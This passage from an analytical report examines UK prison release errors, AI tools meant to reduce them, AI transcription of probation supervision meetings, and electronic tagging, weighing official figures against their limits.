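HMPPS later raised its figure for mistaken releases in the year to March 2025 to 312, because more cases had come to light. Its first full count for the year to March 2026 is 192. Westminster Brief's *Prisoner Releases in Error* (2026) records that an MP put the total for the two years at 441 when ministers answered questions in Parliament on 30 June 2026. The total in the official figures a month later was 504.

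These are minimum figures. HMPPS knows only about errors that somebody reports, and staff often discover one only when the person comes back into custody for another reason. Owens was alarmed that officials accepted this without trying to measure how many errors they were missing, and urged them to do so. Officials then checked 386 randomly chosen releases from the first halves of 2024 and 2025 in which nobody had reported an error. Two people had left a few days too early. Another 14 had left too late, half of them by one day and none by more than 12.

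Officials concluded that the true rate of release in error, including the known cases, was probably below 1%. Owens rightly doubted that the sample could support that. Two errors in 386 cases is a rate of 0.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from under 0.1% to almost 1.9%. The sample as first drawn had also included four errors that HMPPS already knew about, far more than the Office for National Statistics would have expected, and officials replaced them with other cases.

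The 14 late releases matter for judging any remedy. Holding someone past the release date is unlawful detention, and it often has the same causes as releasing someone too soon. HMPPS publishes no figures for late releases, so a prison that became so cautious that it delayed lawful releases would show an improvement in the published statistics.

### The Kebatu case

Hadush Kebatu, an Ethiopian asylum seeker, was serving 12 months in HMP Chelmsford, a prison in Essex, for sexual offences against a 14-year-old girl and a woman. The Home Office had ordered his deportation, and on 24 October 2025 a contractor was due to take him to an immigration removal centre. Instead, a prison manager released him at 10:35 that morning.

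Kebatu's file contained a movement order and an escort record marked "Not For Release", which showed that he was going to the removal centre. It also contained a release licence, which staff had prepared in case the deportation fell through, and his gate pass was marked "release". The digital record had an alert about the high public interest in the case but no "not for release" marker, and reception staff did not routinely check alerts. The manager had learned the discharge process by shadowing colleagues, without formal training, and relied on the licence.

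Kebatu came back to the gate and told staff that he was supposed to be deported. According to the prison service's investigation, managers directed him to the train station so that he could report to probation. The prison did not notify the police until 12:57. Officers arrested him in London two days later, and the government deported him on 28 October. The girl's father told Owens that his daughter had seen a video of Kebatu on social media before anyone contacted the family. The police response cost about £153,000, according to the review.

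A sentence calculator would not have prevented this, because nobody had miscalculated the date. The prison had the right information, but the manager overlooked it among conflicting papers. Software that blocked any release while a deportation order was on the prisoner's file might have worked, but only if staff could not easily override it.

### What the Owens review found

Owens examined 35 cases in detail, and the Ministry of Justice sorted the mistakes into four types. The examples below come from the review.

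| Type of error | What happened | Time wrongly free |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalculated sentence | Staff overlooked an earlier four-month sentence and credited too much remand time to a seven-year term | 174 days |
| Missed information | A prison never activated two short custodial terms that a court had imposed | 579 days |
| Wrong outcome recorded | A court clerk entered a 20-week prison sentence as a non-custodial one | 255 days |
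| Mistaken identity | A prison released a father instead of his son, who had the same name and case number | 5 days |

The man with the seven-year sentence committed a firearms offence while he was out. In 10 of the 35 cases, the person offended when they should have been in custody. Owens judged 80% of the cases serious enough to put the public at greater risk, although she warned against generalising from such a small sample.

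Much of the trouble arises when information passes from the court to the prison. Their computer systems do not exchange data automatically, so staff read a warrant in one system and type its contents into another. At HMP Hull, consultants saw more than 60 emails arrive in the courts inbox within two hours, and found that staff spent nearly 40% of their time searching for emails, sorting paperwork and updating the prison database. Courts often send papers after 16:30, and the prison teams usually stop checking at 17:00. When prisons are overcrowded, courts send prisoners to jails outside their usual area, and the papers can go to the wrong jail.

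The rules have also changed repeatedly. Owens counted 20 changes to release and prison capacity policy between March 2023 and November 2025. The most damaging mistake came when the government introduced the 40% release point in September 2024. It had excluded people who breached restraining orders, but the exclusion did not cover those convicted under an older, repealed version of the offence. Prisons released 38 of them before Parliament amended the law.

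Other observers put more weight on staffing. The Chief Inspector of Prisons blamed inexperienced staff with large caseloads, according to the Commons Library, and the Prison Reform Trust's *PRT comment* (2026) pointed to high turnover and the loss of experienced specialists in sentence calculation. These explanations are compatible with Owens's, because a badly connected system depends on staff who know where it tends to fail.

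### The Wandsworth team and the first AI tools

After Kebatu's release, ministers ordered stronger checks, including a checklist that governors had to complete before any release. More mistaken releases followed, some at HMP Wandsworth in London, and in early November 2025 the government sent digital specialists into prisons. The Prisoners' Advice Service's *HMP Wandsworth to trial AI to stop early release errors* listed tasks that AI might do there: reading and processing paper documents, matching names so that aliases no longer hid past offences, merging separate sets of data, and calculating sentences and release dates. On 11 November the government announced up to £10 million over six months for AI and other technology to reduce mistakes.

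When Owens reported in February 2026, three AI-related tools were in development or on trial:

- A "smart inbox" uses AI to send court warrants to the right prison. In its first full week of testing at Wandsworth, it found 15 warrants a day that courts had sent to the wrong place.
- An alias checker looks for duplicate records, known aliases and misspelt names, and flags them to staff.
- A chatbot answers questions about sentencing policy. Experts in sentence calculation had evaluated it, and developers were still improving its accuracy.

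By April 2026 prisons had tools for reading emails and linking records. The UK government's digital roadmap describes both as AI-enabled but gives no error rates.

### How calculators fail, and how AI fails

Calculating a release date does not require AI. Once staff have entered the offences, terms and remand days correctly, there is only one correct date under the law, and an ordinary program can find it by applying the rules in order. HMPPS introduced such a program, the Calculate Release Dates Service, in 2024. Officials told Owens that it had replaced 45% of the paper calculations and could handle all but about 1.5% of the prison population's sentences. They estimated its accuracy at 99.996%, based on the number of reported bugs.

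That percentage measures how reliably the program applies the rules to the data that staff still type in from the warrants. It does not include mistakes in that data. In the check of 386 releases, specialists ran some past cases through the program and compared the results with their own manual calculations. They could make the comparison in 42 cases, and in four of those, about one in ten, the program produced the wrong date because someone had entered the data incorrectly. The sample is small, but an error rate anywhere near 10% would matter far more than the program's bugs.

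A calculator can also contain the wrong rule, and then it gets every affected case wrong in the same way. If a program had applied the faulty restraining order exclusion exactly as written, it would have approved all 38 releases. Because the errors are consistent, once somebody notices one, staff can search for everyone with the same offence and correct the rule for all of them.

AI that reads documents makes less predictable mistakes than software that follows fixed rules. Emails and scanned warrants vary too much in layout and wording for developers to write a rule for each one, so they use a model that has learned from examples. The model may read 50 warrants correctly and then misread the next because of a poor scan or an unusual phrase. It also can't find a warrant that the court never sent.

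A reading error can then pass unnoticed into the calculation. Suppose the three-year sentence above consists of a two-year term and a consecutive one-year term, but the software records them as concurrent. The calculator takes a third of two years, subtracts the 60 days on remand and gives 183 days left to serve instead of 305. The arithmetic is correct, but the prisoner is released 122 days early. Only someone who checked the original warrant would see the mistake.

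If name-matching software misses an alias, staff may overlook a warrant and release someone who should stay in prison. If it joins the records of two different people, one of them may be kept in prison because of the other's offences. Loosening the criteria for a match makes the first error less likely but the second more likely. The father and son in Owens's table would be hard for the software to tell apart, because they had the same name and case number, and only the date of birth on the paperwork showed which of them had bail.

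The 15 misdirected warrants a day at Wandsworth are good evidence that the smart inbox was addressing a real problem. But Owens doesn't say how many warrants it missed or sent to the wrong prison, which we would also need to know to judge how well it works. She expected the new tools to reduce errors somewhat, but called them "sticking plasters" on a system that needed proper connections between courts and prisons. Prisons had used the calculator for longer, but she wrote that she had seen no persuasive evidence that it was yet reducing errors.

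### The £82 million package

The government published the review on 15 April 2026, accepted its 33 recommendations in principle and announced up to £82 million to act on them. The government's *Digital overhaul of prison system to drive down release errors* breaks down this funding.

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Better data-gathering technology and a new identity system, Justice ID | Up to £50 million |
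| Digitising the paper processes behind sentence calculation, including smart inboxes in every reception prison | £20 million |
| More manual checks in the courts, with 165 extra specialist staff | £8 million |
| Automating sentence calculations | £4 million |

Justice ID is meant to give each person who enters prison a single digital identity, from arrest to supervision in the community. Prisons would confirm it with fingerprints or facial scans at key points, including release. Fingerprint trials began in a few prisons in August 2026, and in September the ministry finished testing a prototype that combines information from different services for probation staff.

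Biometric checks should be good at preventing mistaken releases caused by confused identity, but not those caused by a miscalculated sentence or a lost warrant. A fingerprint scan would not have stopped the mistaken release of Hadush Kebatu from Chelmsford prison, because it would have correctly confirmed his identity.

The change closest to what Owens wanted is a direct link that sends sentencing data from courts to prisons. The government planned to start enabling it in December 2026. With reliable data from the court, staff would have less to retype and AI would have fewer emails to interpret, so the smart inbox may be temporary.

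### Did recorded errors fall by a third?

With the package, the government announced that recorded releases in error had fallen by 32% from the same period a year earlier. It attributed the fall to the previous autumn's measures, which it described as stronger prison checks and AI tools. The UK government's *Releases in Error from 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2026*, published the same day, counted 179 errors. That is 32% fewer than the 262 that HMPPS first reported for the year to March 2025.

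There had been less time to add cases to the 179 than to the other count. HMPPS normally keeps adding cases until 7 June before it publishes a year's figures, but the 179 was published two weeks after the year ended. The UK government's *Releases in Error from 1 April 2025 to 31 October 2025* had warned that figures for recent months tend to rise. In November 2025 ministers reported 91 errors for April to October, and by April 2026 the count for those seven months had risen to 129.

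In July, HMPPS compared the two years more fairly by counting only the errors reported by early June after each year ended. Errors fell from 258 to 192, or by 26%. More than half of that fall could come from the restraining order mistake, which added 38 cases to the earlier year and had no equivalent in the later one. Without those 38 cases, errors fell from 220 to 192, or by about 13%.

The monthly figures are more encouraging. From April to November 2025 there were 145 recorded errors, an average of 18 a month. From December to March there were 34, or eight to nine a month. Even if late reports raised the last four months by as much as they raised the April to October count, the average would be about 12, still a third below the earlier level. A drop in releases cannot explain much of the fall. According to the UK government's *Offender management statistics quarterly* (2026), prisons released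 12,977 people from sentences in January to March 2026, only 2% fewer than a year before.

Something probably did improve in the winter of 2025–26, but AI is not the most likely reason. The smart inbox and the alias checker were still in development or on trial in late February 2026, and the government reported the wider deployment in April, after the year had ended. The other measures fit the timing better. Governors had the new checklist from the autumn. Court staff had to confirm orders aloud with the judge before finalising them. A courts hotline for prisons checking warrants dealt with more than 1,000 urgent queries between December and mid-April. Prison staff may also have become more careful after recently seeing colleagues at Chelmsford face disciplinary proceedings.

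There is some direct but anecdotal evidence for the manual checks. Owens heard that the checklist had stopped mistaken releases at HMP Pentonville and HMP Onley, but staff at Chelmsford told her that many of its questions were irrelevant and confusing.

The calculator had reached every prison by July 2024, and the year to March 2025 had the most errors on record. The release rules were changing at the same time, so timing alone does not show that the program was to blame. It would also be a mistake to credit AI with the later fall in errors on the basis of timing alone.

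The ministry could isolate a tool's effect by introducing it in randomly chosen prisons first and comparing them with the rest. But counting releases in error would not be enough, because they are too rare. At 192 a year, about 48 would occur in each half of the prison system over six months. If the tool prevented a quarter of them, the half using it would have roughly 36 and the other half 48, a difference that chance alone often produces.

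The ministry would learn more by counting everyday events, such as misdirected warrants and wrong dates that staff corrected before release, and by measuring how long each misdirected warrant took to reach the right prison. Specialists could also recalculate a random sample of releases from both groups of prisons, counting late releases as well as early ones. If staff recorded which check caught each mistake, the ministry could distinguish the effects of the smart inbox from those of the hotline.

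### Errors under the October 2026 rules

HMPPS has not yet published a count of releases in error that covers the progression model. Xinhua's report on the first day's releases mentions no such errors, but that is little reassurance because many are discovered months later.

There are reasons to expect some mistaken releases under the new model. The 38 in 2024 happened in the first tranche of the 40% scheme, and the new model has ten tranches. The late changes to the exclusions add to the risk. Pia Sinha, the Prison Reform Trust's chief executive, said the exemptions "disrupted the careful planning" that the changes required (Hewson, 2026, *PRT comment*).

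Developers had been updating the calculator for the Sentencing Act since at least June, and the postponed start gave staff an extra month to prepare. The next official figures on releases in error may be harder to find. HMPPS does not intend to publish its annual digest for 2026–27, the year the new rules began, and is reviewing how it will release the prison security statistics, which include those figures.

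## AI notes of probation meetings

Probation staff add to a person's record for much of the sentence, and AI now drafts many of the entries. Officers must keep a note of every supervision meeting. Justice Transcribe, a tool that the MoJ and HMPPS developed, records the meeting and drafts the note.

### From recording to case file

The officer records the conversation, and speech recognition software turns the sound into text. Such software cuts the audio into very short slices and calculates which words were most likely spoken. It uses context to choose between words that sound alike, such as "weak" and "week". It usually also tries to separate the voices so readers can tell who said what.

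A half-hour conversation is about 4,500 words long, far too long for a case record, so a language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, condenses the transcript into a structured summary. Language models produce text a fragment at a time, picking a likely continuation of the text so far. The summary is usually faithful to the transcript, but this process does not guarantee that every sentence matches something a person said.

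The officer then reads the draft, corrects it and adds it to the person's record. The AI search function in probation's case management system, nDelius, finds notes similar in meaning to the search, even when the wording differs or contains misspellings, as McClory-Tiarks and colleagues explain. An officer who was not at the meeting may therefore come across one line of a summary months later without having read the rest of the note.

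### Models, consent and storage

The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, a progress report on the department's AI strategy, says Justice Transcribe uses speech recognition but does not name the speech software or the language model. It lists the tool's algorithmic transparency record as still in progress, although by then staff had used the tool for 1.5 million meetings.

The ministry calls the tool "in-house", but it may still use another company's software to process the audio. Minute, another government transcription tool, sends recordings to commercial services from Microsoft or Amazon, depending on the length and quality of the audio, according to its code page. If Justice Transcribe works in a similar way, its accuracy could change when a supplier updates its software.

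HMPPS's general privacy notice says that the MoJ is legally responsible for the personal information probation holds, and that staff need this information to carry out sentences. This suggests that the legal basis is public duty, in which case probation would not need a person's consent to record a meeting. That would not settle whether the person can object.

The Scottish Children's Reporter Administration (SCRA), which handles the cases of children in trouble or in need of protection, has dealt with this more clearly. It uses an AI tool called Beam Notes to record interviews with witnesses. According to SCRA's *Beam Notes Privacy Information* (2026), staff tell witnesses at the start that they are using it. The legal basis is public task rather than consent, but if a witness objects, a member of staff will type the statement instead.

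People on licence would find it harder to object to a recording than witnesses would. They have to attend the meeting, and they may fear that refusing will look uncooperative to an officer who can start a recall. A right to object would be of little use to them unless the officer explained it and made clear that using it had no consequences.

The Explorer does not specify how long the ministry keeps the audio. Deleting recordings quickly protects privacy and limits what McClory-Tiarks and colleagues call function creep, in which an organisation collects data for one purpose and then uses it for another, such as policing or immigration enforcement. But once a recording is deleted, nobody can use it to settle a dispute about what was said.

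### From pilots to every probation officer

In late 2024 the ministry set up the Justice AI Unit (2025) for projects of this kind. During 2025 the ministry tested the tool and piloted it in Kent, Surrey, Sussex and Wales. In an answer to Parliament on 20 October 2025, a minister called the early evaluations "positive" but gave no figures (Parallel Parliament, *Probation*, 2025). The same month David Lammy, then Justice Secretary, announced that 1,000 probation officers would get the tool (So, *UK justice ministry to implement AI-powered transcription tool for offender conversations*, 2025).

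All probation officers received Justice Transcribe in February and March 2026, according to Scottish Legal News. The Ministry of Justice puts their number at over 12,000. The first edition of the ministry's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) counted the meetings that staff had summarised from 7 October 2025 onwards, and the ministry has since updated the total three times. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from those totals.

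| Date of count | Meetings summarised so far | Average per day since the previous count | Hours saved, if each meeting saves 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February 2026 | 150,000 | 1,200 | 25,000 |
| 2 June 2026 | 800,000 | 5,900 | 133,000 |
| 29 July 2026 | 1,200,000 | 7,000 | 200,000 |
| 14 September 2026 | 1,500,000 | 6,400 | 250,000 |

The daily averages are approximate because the ministry gives each total as "over" a round number. They rose fivefold after the national rollout and then levelled off. The small drop in August and September could come from the rounding or summer holidays.

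Since June, staff have used the tool to summarise about four meetings per officer per week. That is probably far fewer than they hold, since one officer in the pilot described having ten appointments in one day. The ministry says its count does not represent all probation meetings, so officers are either choosing when to use the tool or finding that it doesn't suit some appointments.

### The 10-minute assumption

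An HMPPS team called Probation Workforce Transformation advised that, "as a broad operational assumption", the tool may save around 10 minutes per meeting. In August, the Ministry of Justice multiplied this by 1.2 million meetings to get the 200,000 hours in the table.

This total is the number of meetings expressed in different units, so it rises whenever staff use the tool, whether or not they save any time. In the small print, the ministry calls the total "an illustrative estimate only" and warns that it does not account for differences in the length and type of meetings, in how staff use the tool or in the quality of the summaries.

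Lammy left out the warning when he described the time saved. The Ministry of Justice's *Building a faster, fairer, and more accessible system with AI* quotes him as saying that the trials had helped record more than 150,000 meetings, "saving 25,000 hours of time", which works out at about 10 minutes per meeting. In June 2026 he spoke of "thousands of days of admin work saved for our probation staff", a phrase that appears in the ministry's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*. The total published that month, about 133,000 hours, is equivalent to nearly 18,000 working days, but it also relies on the assumed saving of 10 minutes per meeting.

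The true saving depends on three durations:

minutes saved = time to write the note unaided − time to set up the recording − time to check and correct the draft

Suppose an officer would have spent 18 minutes writing a note. If setting up the recording takes two minutes and checking the draft takes six, the tool saves 10 minutes, or only two if the draft is poor and takes 14 minutes to correct. After a short appointment that needed only a four-minute note, using the tool could easily take longer than writing the note. The ministry does not say whether its 10-minute figure allows for checking.

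Even a correct figure for the officer could leave out work that the tool creates for other people. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues report that when Hertfordshire Constabulary tried using language models to write witness statements, the officers taking the statements had less to do, but the disclosure officer and the prosecutors had more, because they had to disclose every version the tool produced. In probation, the extra work might fall on staff who answer requests for recordings, or on managers who have to compare a disputed note with the transcript.

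### The forecast of 450,000 hours a year

The largest figure in circulation is a forecast. In June 2026 the Ministry of Justice reported that "current modelling" showed an expected workload reduction of around 450,000 hours a year for sentence management practitioners, the staff who supervise people through their sentences. It described this as a modelled estimate and "not a measure of observed time saved". The model's three inputs are how many staff adopt the tool, how much time it saves per meeting and how many meetings there are in a year. The ministry did not publish the values it used for them. It mentioned a forecast again in the introduction to its August document, but the document contained no figure for one.

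The published data allows a rough check of the 450,000 hours. If the model also uses 10 minutes per meeting, that total requires 2.7 million meetings a year, or about 7,400 a day. Staff summarised about 6,700 a day between 2 June and 14 September 2026. At that rate they would summarise nearly 2.5 million in a year, or about 410,000 hours at 10 minutes each.

So the forecast is plausible about how much staff would use the tool. Actual use is already at about nine-tenths of the level the forecast seems to need, although the meeting count may include some staff whom the forecast leaves out. The forecast is weaker on the time saved per meeting, which the meeting count does not measure. If the average saving were five minutes instead of 10, the same 2.7 million meetings would save 225,000 hours.

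Saving 450,000 hours a year across 12,000 officers would give each officer about 37 hours, or one working week. That would be a useful gain, though it sounds much less dramatic than the national total. Officers would not necessarily spend the time supervising people more closely.

### The pilot results and the staff ratings

The Ministry of Justice's *Speech AI* gives two early results, a 75% reduction in note-taking time and a staff rating of 4.5 out of 5 for usability and effectiveness. It does not give the number of officers or meetings, or explain how the time was measured. A government summary, *Reducing administrative burden for justice professionals with AI transcription*, attributes the 75% to "early pilot testing" but does not describe the method either. The pilots should have produced better evidence, because the ministry could have timed officers with and without the tool.

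The Ministry of Justice's *AI in Action*, on the same website, reports a 50% cut in note-taking time. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues also cite a "reported 50% reduction", but they took it from the ministry, so it is not independent confirmation. The 50% and 75% figures may come from different stages of the pilot. A 10-minute saving would be a 75% cut if a note used to take about 13 minutes, and a 50% cut if it took 20. Without knowing how long officers used to spend on a note, nobody can tell whether either figure supports the 10-minute assumption.

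The ministry also published a comment from an officer in the pilot, who had finished all the notes for ten appointments on the same day: "I walked out at 8pm with everything logged." Previously, the officer had spent the whole next morning catching up. This is one person's account, chosen by the organisation promoting the tool, but the benefit it describes is believable. It also suggests a heavy workload, since the officer was pleased to finish at 8pm.

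Ratings from the national rollout are even higher. By 2 June 2026 staff had submitted over 63,000 reviews inside the application, averaging 4.7 stars out of 5. The reviews were voluntary, so the ministry warns against treating them as representative of all users. Staff left about one review for every 13 summarised meetings, and some officers must have left several, because there were far more reviews than officers.

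The ratings are good evidence that many officers like the tool, but poor evidence that its summaries are accurate, because an officer who doesn't notice an omission has no reason to give a lower rating.

Staff have also told the ministry that they engage better with people when they aren't taking notes. This is plausible, since it is hard to write and talk at the same time. But McClory-Tiarks and colleagues raise the possibility that taking notes by hand may help an officer engage with someone and build a relationship. A person may also talk less freely when a machine is recording every word. Staff ratings cannot settle this because they don't include the views of the people under supervision.

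### The National Audit Office case study

The National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement*, published on 14 October 2026, is the first in a series on how public bodies have become more productive. It covers the decisions, governance, testing, implementation and evaluation methods behind Justice Transcribe, and draws lessons from each stage. The auditors recommend five steps to other organisations:

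1. Identify opportunities for improvement.
2. Develop solutions that meet operational needs.
3. Implement the change at scale.
4. Realise the benefits and sustain them.
5. Make the improvement part of normal operations.

According to Scottish Legal News, the main lessons are to involve frontline staff, test a tool before deploying it more widely and use feedback so that the gains last. It also reports that staff spent less time writing notes, produced better records and engaged more effectively with the people they supervise.

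The National Audit Office published this advice for managers as an "insight", its category for learning and best practice, rather than as a value-for-money report. The advice is built around a project that the auditors thought others could learn from. Their approval of how the ministry introduced the tool deserves some weight, because government technology projects often fail by skipping the steps the ministry took.

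The case study is less useful as evidence of hours saved. Scottish Legal News quotes its estimate that the tool "could save" 450,000 staff hours a year, which matches the forecast the ministry had published four months earlier. Neither that article nor the auditors' own summary mentions separate timing of officers' work. The number should therefore be treated as a ministry forecast, even when a news story attributes it to the auditors.

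### How the notes can go wrong

The software can make errors when it transcribes the speech or when it shortens the transcript. The examples below are invented and concern a man on licence.

| Type of error | What happened in the meeting | What the note records | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misheard word | He says he didn't see his former partner | He saw his former partner | Probation suspects him of breaking a no-contact condition |
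| Wrong speaker | The officer asks whether he is drinking again, and he says no | He is drinking again | The officer tests him more often or considers recall |
| Invented statement | Nobody mentions drugs | He reports no drug use | The next officer believes that someone has asked |
| Lost nuance | He has slept at his brother's "most nights" since a row with his girlfriend | He is in contact with his brother | Nobody asks why he is away from his approved address |

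Speech recognition is most likely to get words wrong when there is background noise, two people talk at once or someone mumbles. Modern programs tend to produce a fluent sentence even when they make a mistake, so the mistake is harder to spot than the gibberish older programs produced. For example, "I did see her" reads as naturally as "I didn't see her".

Language models are known to invent statements. If most notes of this kind have a line about drugs, the model may predict that one comes next and write it even when the subject never came up. In a risk record this is worse than a gap, because an officer who sees a blank under "drugs" will probably ask about it, while one who reads that the man reports no drug use may not.

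Loss of nuance is harder to prevent, because a summary that cuts 4,500 words to 250 leaves out over 90% of them. Which remarks matter depends on the person's history. A row with a girlfriend may be trivial for a shoplifter but could be the most important thing a man with convictions for domestic violence says all month. An officer who knows the case will recognise that, but a model working only from the transcript lacks the history needed to do so.

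The recording also misses anything silent. If the man smelled of alcohol, had a bruise on his face or took a long time to answer a simple question, the officer has to add that to the note. A tidy draft could make this easier to forget, because it already looks finished.

Wrongly recording a breach harms the person on licence, who could face 56 days back in prison. False reassurance is more likely to harm someone else, such as a former partner, and is less likely to be discovered because nobody investigates a note that records no problems.

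### Accents and the limits of an accuracy score

Speech recognition software learns from recordings of people talking, and it generally makes more mistakes with kinds of speech that were rare in those recordings. These can include strong regional accents, the speech of people who learned English as adults, slang, and speech affected by a disability or brain injury. Many people on probation speak in at least one of these ways.

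If the tool makes more mistakes with some groups, their records will be less reliable unless officers spend longer correcting them. Those corrections would reduce the time saved on these cases, and a busy officer might not make them. Uncorrected errors could also affect the risk assessment, because staff rely partly on the case record when they answer questions about a person's drinking, attitudes or relationships.

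The usual measure of transcription quality is the word error rate. A tester compares the software's transcript with a correct one, and counts the words that it replaced (S), left out (D) or added (I). The tester then divides the sum by the number of words in the correct version (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

At an error rate of 5%, a 4,500-word conversation would contain about 225 mistakes. Most would be harmless, such as "a" for "the". But changing "didn't" to "did" also counts as one mistake, adding only 0.02 percentage points to the rate. A transcript with a very low error rate can therefore still contain an error that sends someone back to prison. The error rate also doesn't cover the summary, which is the part most people will read.

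A fairer test would count serious errors per meeting, report them separately for different groups of speakers, and make the same count for notes that officers wrote themselves. The comparison matters because officers forget and misremember things, and one who writes up ten appointments the next morning will probably mix some of them up. A draft made from a recording could well be more accurate. Justice Transcribe could make errors and still be an improvement, but the ministry would need to have measured both kinds of note to know.

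### The ministry's safeguards

The ministry's main protection is human review. In an answer on 17 July 2026, recorded in UK Parliament's *Administration of Justice* (2026), it said that a "suitably qualified person" reviews the output of its AI tools before anyone relies on it. It also said that it requires testing of all its AI tools for accuracy, bias, fairness and reliability before deployment, and monitors them afterwards. The answer covered AI tools in general and gave no test results for any of them.

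The qualified person for Justice Transcribe is the officer who held the meeting. This is a strength because someone who heard the conversation can often spot a wrong statement at once.

However, a thorough check takes longer than the tool is supposed to save. Listening again to a half-hour meeting takes 30 minutes, and reading its 4,500-word transcript takes nearly 20 at an ordinary pace. If the tool saves only 10 minutes, officers who use it to save time must be checking most summaries against memory. That works best straight after the meeting, and false statements are easier to notice this way than omissions.

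McClory-Tiarks and colleagues warn about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily, which they think heavy workloads could worsen. They also point out that careful checking may add to the administrative burden. Their paper reviews other research and reports no test of Justice Transcribe, so it identifies possible problems without measuring how common they are. In Celcis' webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, speakers discussed new research into how social workers and councils in the UK, who face similar choices, decide when to use such tools.

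### What the ministry has measured

The June and August editions of the ministry's data on Justice Transcribe report the number of meetings and an assumed saving in hours, and the June edition also gives star ratings. Neither includes an error rate. The nearest official statement on accuracy came in January 2026, when a justice minister said that tests of AI transcription in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber, a tribunal, had "evidenced strong accuracy", according to Parallel Parliament's *Criminal Proceedings* (2026). Even if the tests were sound, the result may not apply to probation. People at a hearing mostly speak in turn and know they are on the record, while a supervision meeting is an informal conversation, sometimes with a person who is upset or drunk.

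In April 2026 the Ministry of Justice announced a study of whether Justice Transcribe could meet the accuracy standards required for transcripts of Crown Court proceedings. By then every probation officer had it. The two decisions may be consistent, because a court transcript has to be word for word and a case note does not. But a note can contribute to a decision to recall someone to prison, so it would be reasonable to hold its key facts to a similar standard.

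Reviewers could measure the rate of serious errors by taking a random sample of meetings, with suitable privacy protections, and comparing each final note with the recording. If they checked 300 notes and found no serious errors, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%, which would still allow for up to 15,000 seriously wrong notes among 1.5 million. To lower that limit to one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 notes without a serious error. At 45 minutes per note, the larger check would take 2,250 hours, or 0.5% of the time the ministry expects the tool to save in a year.

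The results would also be useful beyond supervision meetings, because the ministry is extending the technology to decisions made earlier in a case. The AI Action Plan Explorer describes a pilot in which a similar tool drafts notes of the interviews that probation staff hold before writing a pre-sentence report, which helps a judge choose the sentence. Staff review the notes, which are only one of several sources for the report.

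A mistake in a pre-sentence report could affect the sentence, but the defendant's lawyer normally sees the report and can challenge it in court. Nobody routinely checks notes of supervision meetings in this way. Officers could add a simple check by reading the main points aloud before the person leaves. People would be quicker to correct errors that count against them than errors in their favour, but the man in the example could at least say that he had not seen his former partner.

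## Tags, online check-ins and automated alerts after release

Supervision notes mostly record what a person tells a probation officer. An electronic tag lets the officer check parts of that account, such as whether the person was at home at midnight. Fixed rules generate the tag alerts, and staff decide how to respond.

The National Audit Office's *Electronic monitoring* (2026), published in July, is the fullest public account of how electronic tagging works. The audit covers ordering, fitting, monitoring and enforcement, and mentions no AI in any of them. It concludes that the system is not working as intended and puts the public at risk.

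### What the tags detect

Two companies run the tagging service under contract. Allied Universal supplies the tags and the software that collects their signals, while Serco fits them and runs a 24-hour monitoring centre. People on licence may wear one of three types of tag, usually on the ankle.

| Type of tag | What it measures | What sets off an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Radio frequency | Whether the wearer is near a unit in the home | The unit loses the signal during curfew hours |
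| GPS | Where the wearer is | The wearer enters a banned area or leaves a permitted one |
| Alcohol | Alcohol in the wearer's sweat | Readings suggest that the wearer has been drinking |

The software compares each position from a GPS tag with a boundary on a map. If probation has banned someone from the streets around a victim's home, the software raises an alert when the person enters them. If the person has to stay inside a restriction zone, it raises an alert when they leave. GPS positions can be several metres off, and worse among tall buildings, so a person walking along a boundary can set off an alert without crossing it. A flat battery or a damaged strap can also cause an alert.

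An ordinary program can apply all these rules, but it knows nothing about the reasons for a breach.

### How long people wear them

Tagging is the default under the progression model, but for most people the tag comes off long before intensive supervision ends. The National Audit Office says someone released after a third of their sentence wears it until the 40% point. The Ministry of Justice exempts anyone who would wear a tag for fewer than 30 days.

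The gap between a third and 40% is one-fifteenth of the sentence. That is less than 30 days for sentences under 450 days, so people sentenced to less than about 15 months get no tag by default. The table applies the rule to several sentence lengths.

| Sentence | Released after | Default tag lasts | Intensive supervision lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 months | No tag (24 days is too short) | 4 months |
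| 18 months | 6 months | 36 days | 6 months |
| 3 years | 12 months | 73 days | 12 months |
| 6 years | 24 months | 146 days | 24 months |
| 6 years, serious violent or sexual offence | 36 months | 12 months | 12 months |

Except for the last group, the default tag covers at most a fifth of the supervised period.

If the ministry applied the rule in this form, few of the roughly 700 people who left prison on 1 October 2026 can have qualified for a default tag. They were serving less than 575 days and had already reached the one-third point of their sentences, so the 40% point was at most 38 days away. A prisoner who had served six and a half months of an 18-month sentence, for example, would have reached the 40% point in about three weeks.

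Probation can tag people for other reasons. One scheme covers those who may commit domestic abuse after release, whatever their original offence. Clinks lists curfews, exclusion zones, GPS tracking and alcohol monitoring among the conditions that probation can add. The domestic abuse scheme ran in eight of the 12 probation regions, and the ministry planned to extend it to the rest from September 2026. Another scheme requires burglars, thieves and robbers in 19 police force areas to wear GPS tags if they have served sentences of a year or more.

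Staff can also decide that a tag is unsuitable, for example because the person is homeless. A curfew needs an address, and a GPS tag needs regular charging. The Ministry of Justice's *New measures to tackle prison drones, drugs and boost employment* (2026) reports that 83% of prison leavers had housing on their first night out in the year to March 2026. It gives a reoffending rate of 72% for people released without accommodation and 38% for those who had it, so one of the groups most likely to reoffend is also one of the hardest to tag. The ministry is introducing a digital service to help staff find housing for prison leavers, which could reduce reoffending and make more people suitable for tagging.

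### Late and missing tags

After Serco took over the service in May 2024, its backlog of visits to fit, check or remove tags rose from 1,200 that month to 7,000 in October, shortly after the 40% release scheme began. By November the backlog was below 400, the level HMPPS considers tolerable, and by March 2026 Serco was meeting all its contractual targets.

The targets are less demanding than they sound. Serco meets the one for fitting adults' tags if, in 95% of cases, it makes two attempts by midnight on the day after it receives the order, whether or not they succeed. In February 2026 Serco met the target, but only 62% of the people it visited had a tag after two attempts. Over the whole of 2025 the figure was 45%.

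Some failed visits are not Serco's fault, because people are out or refuse the tag, or because orders arrive late or contain the wrong address. HMPPS is introducing a digital order form to reduce such mistakes, but about 21% of orders made with it still contained errors in May 2026.

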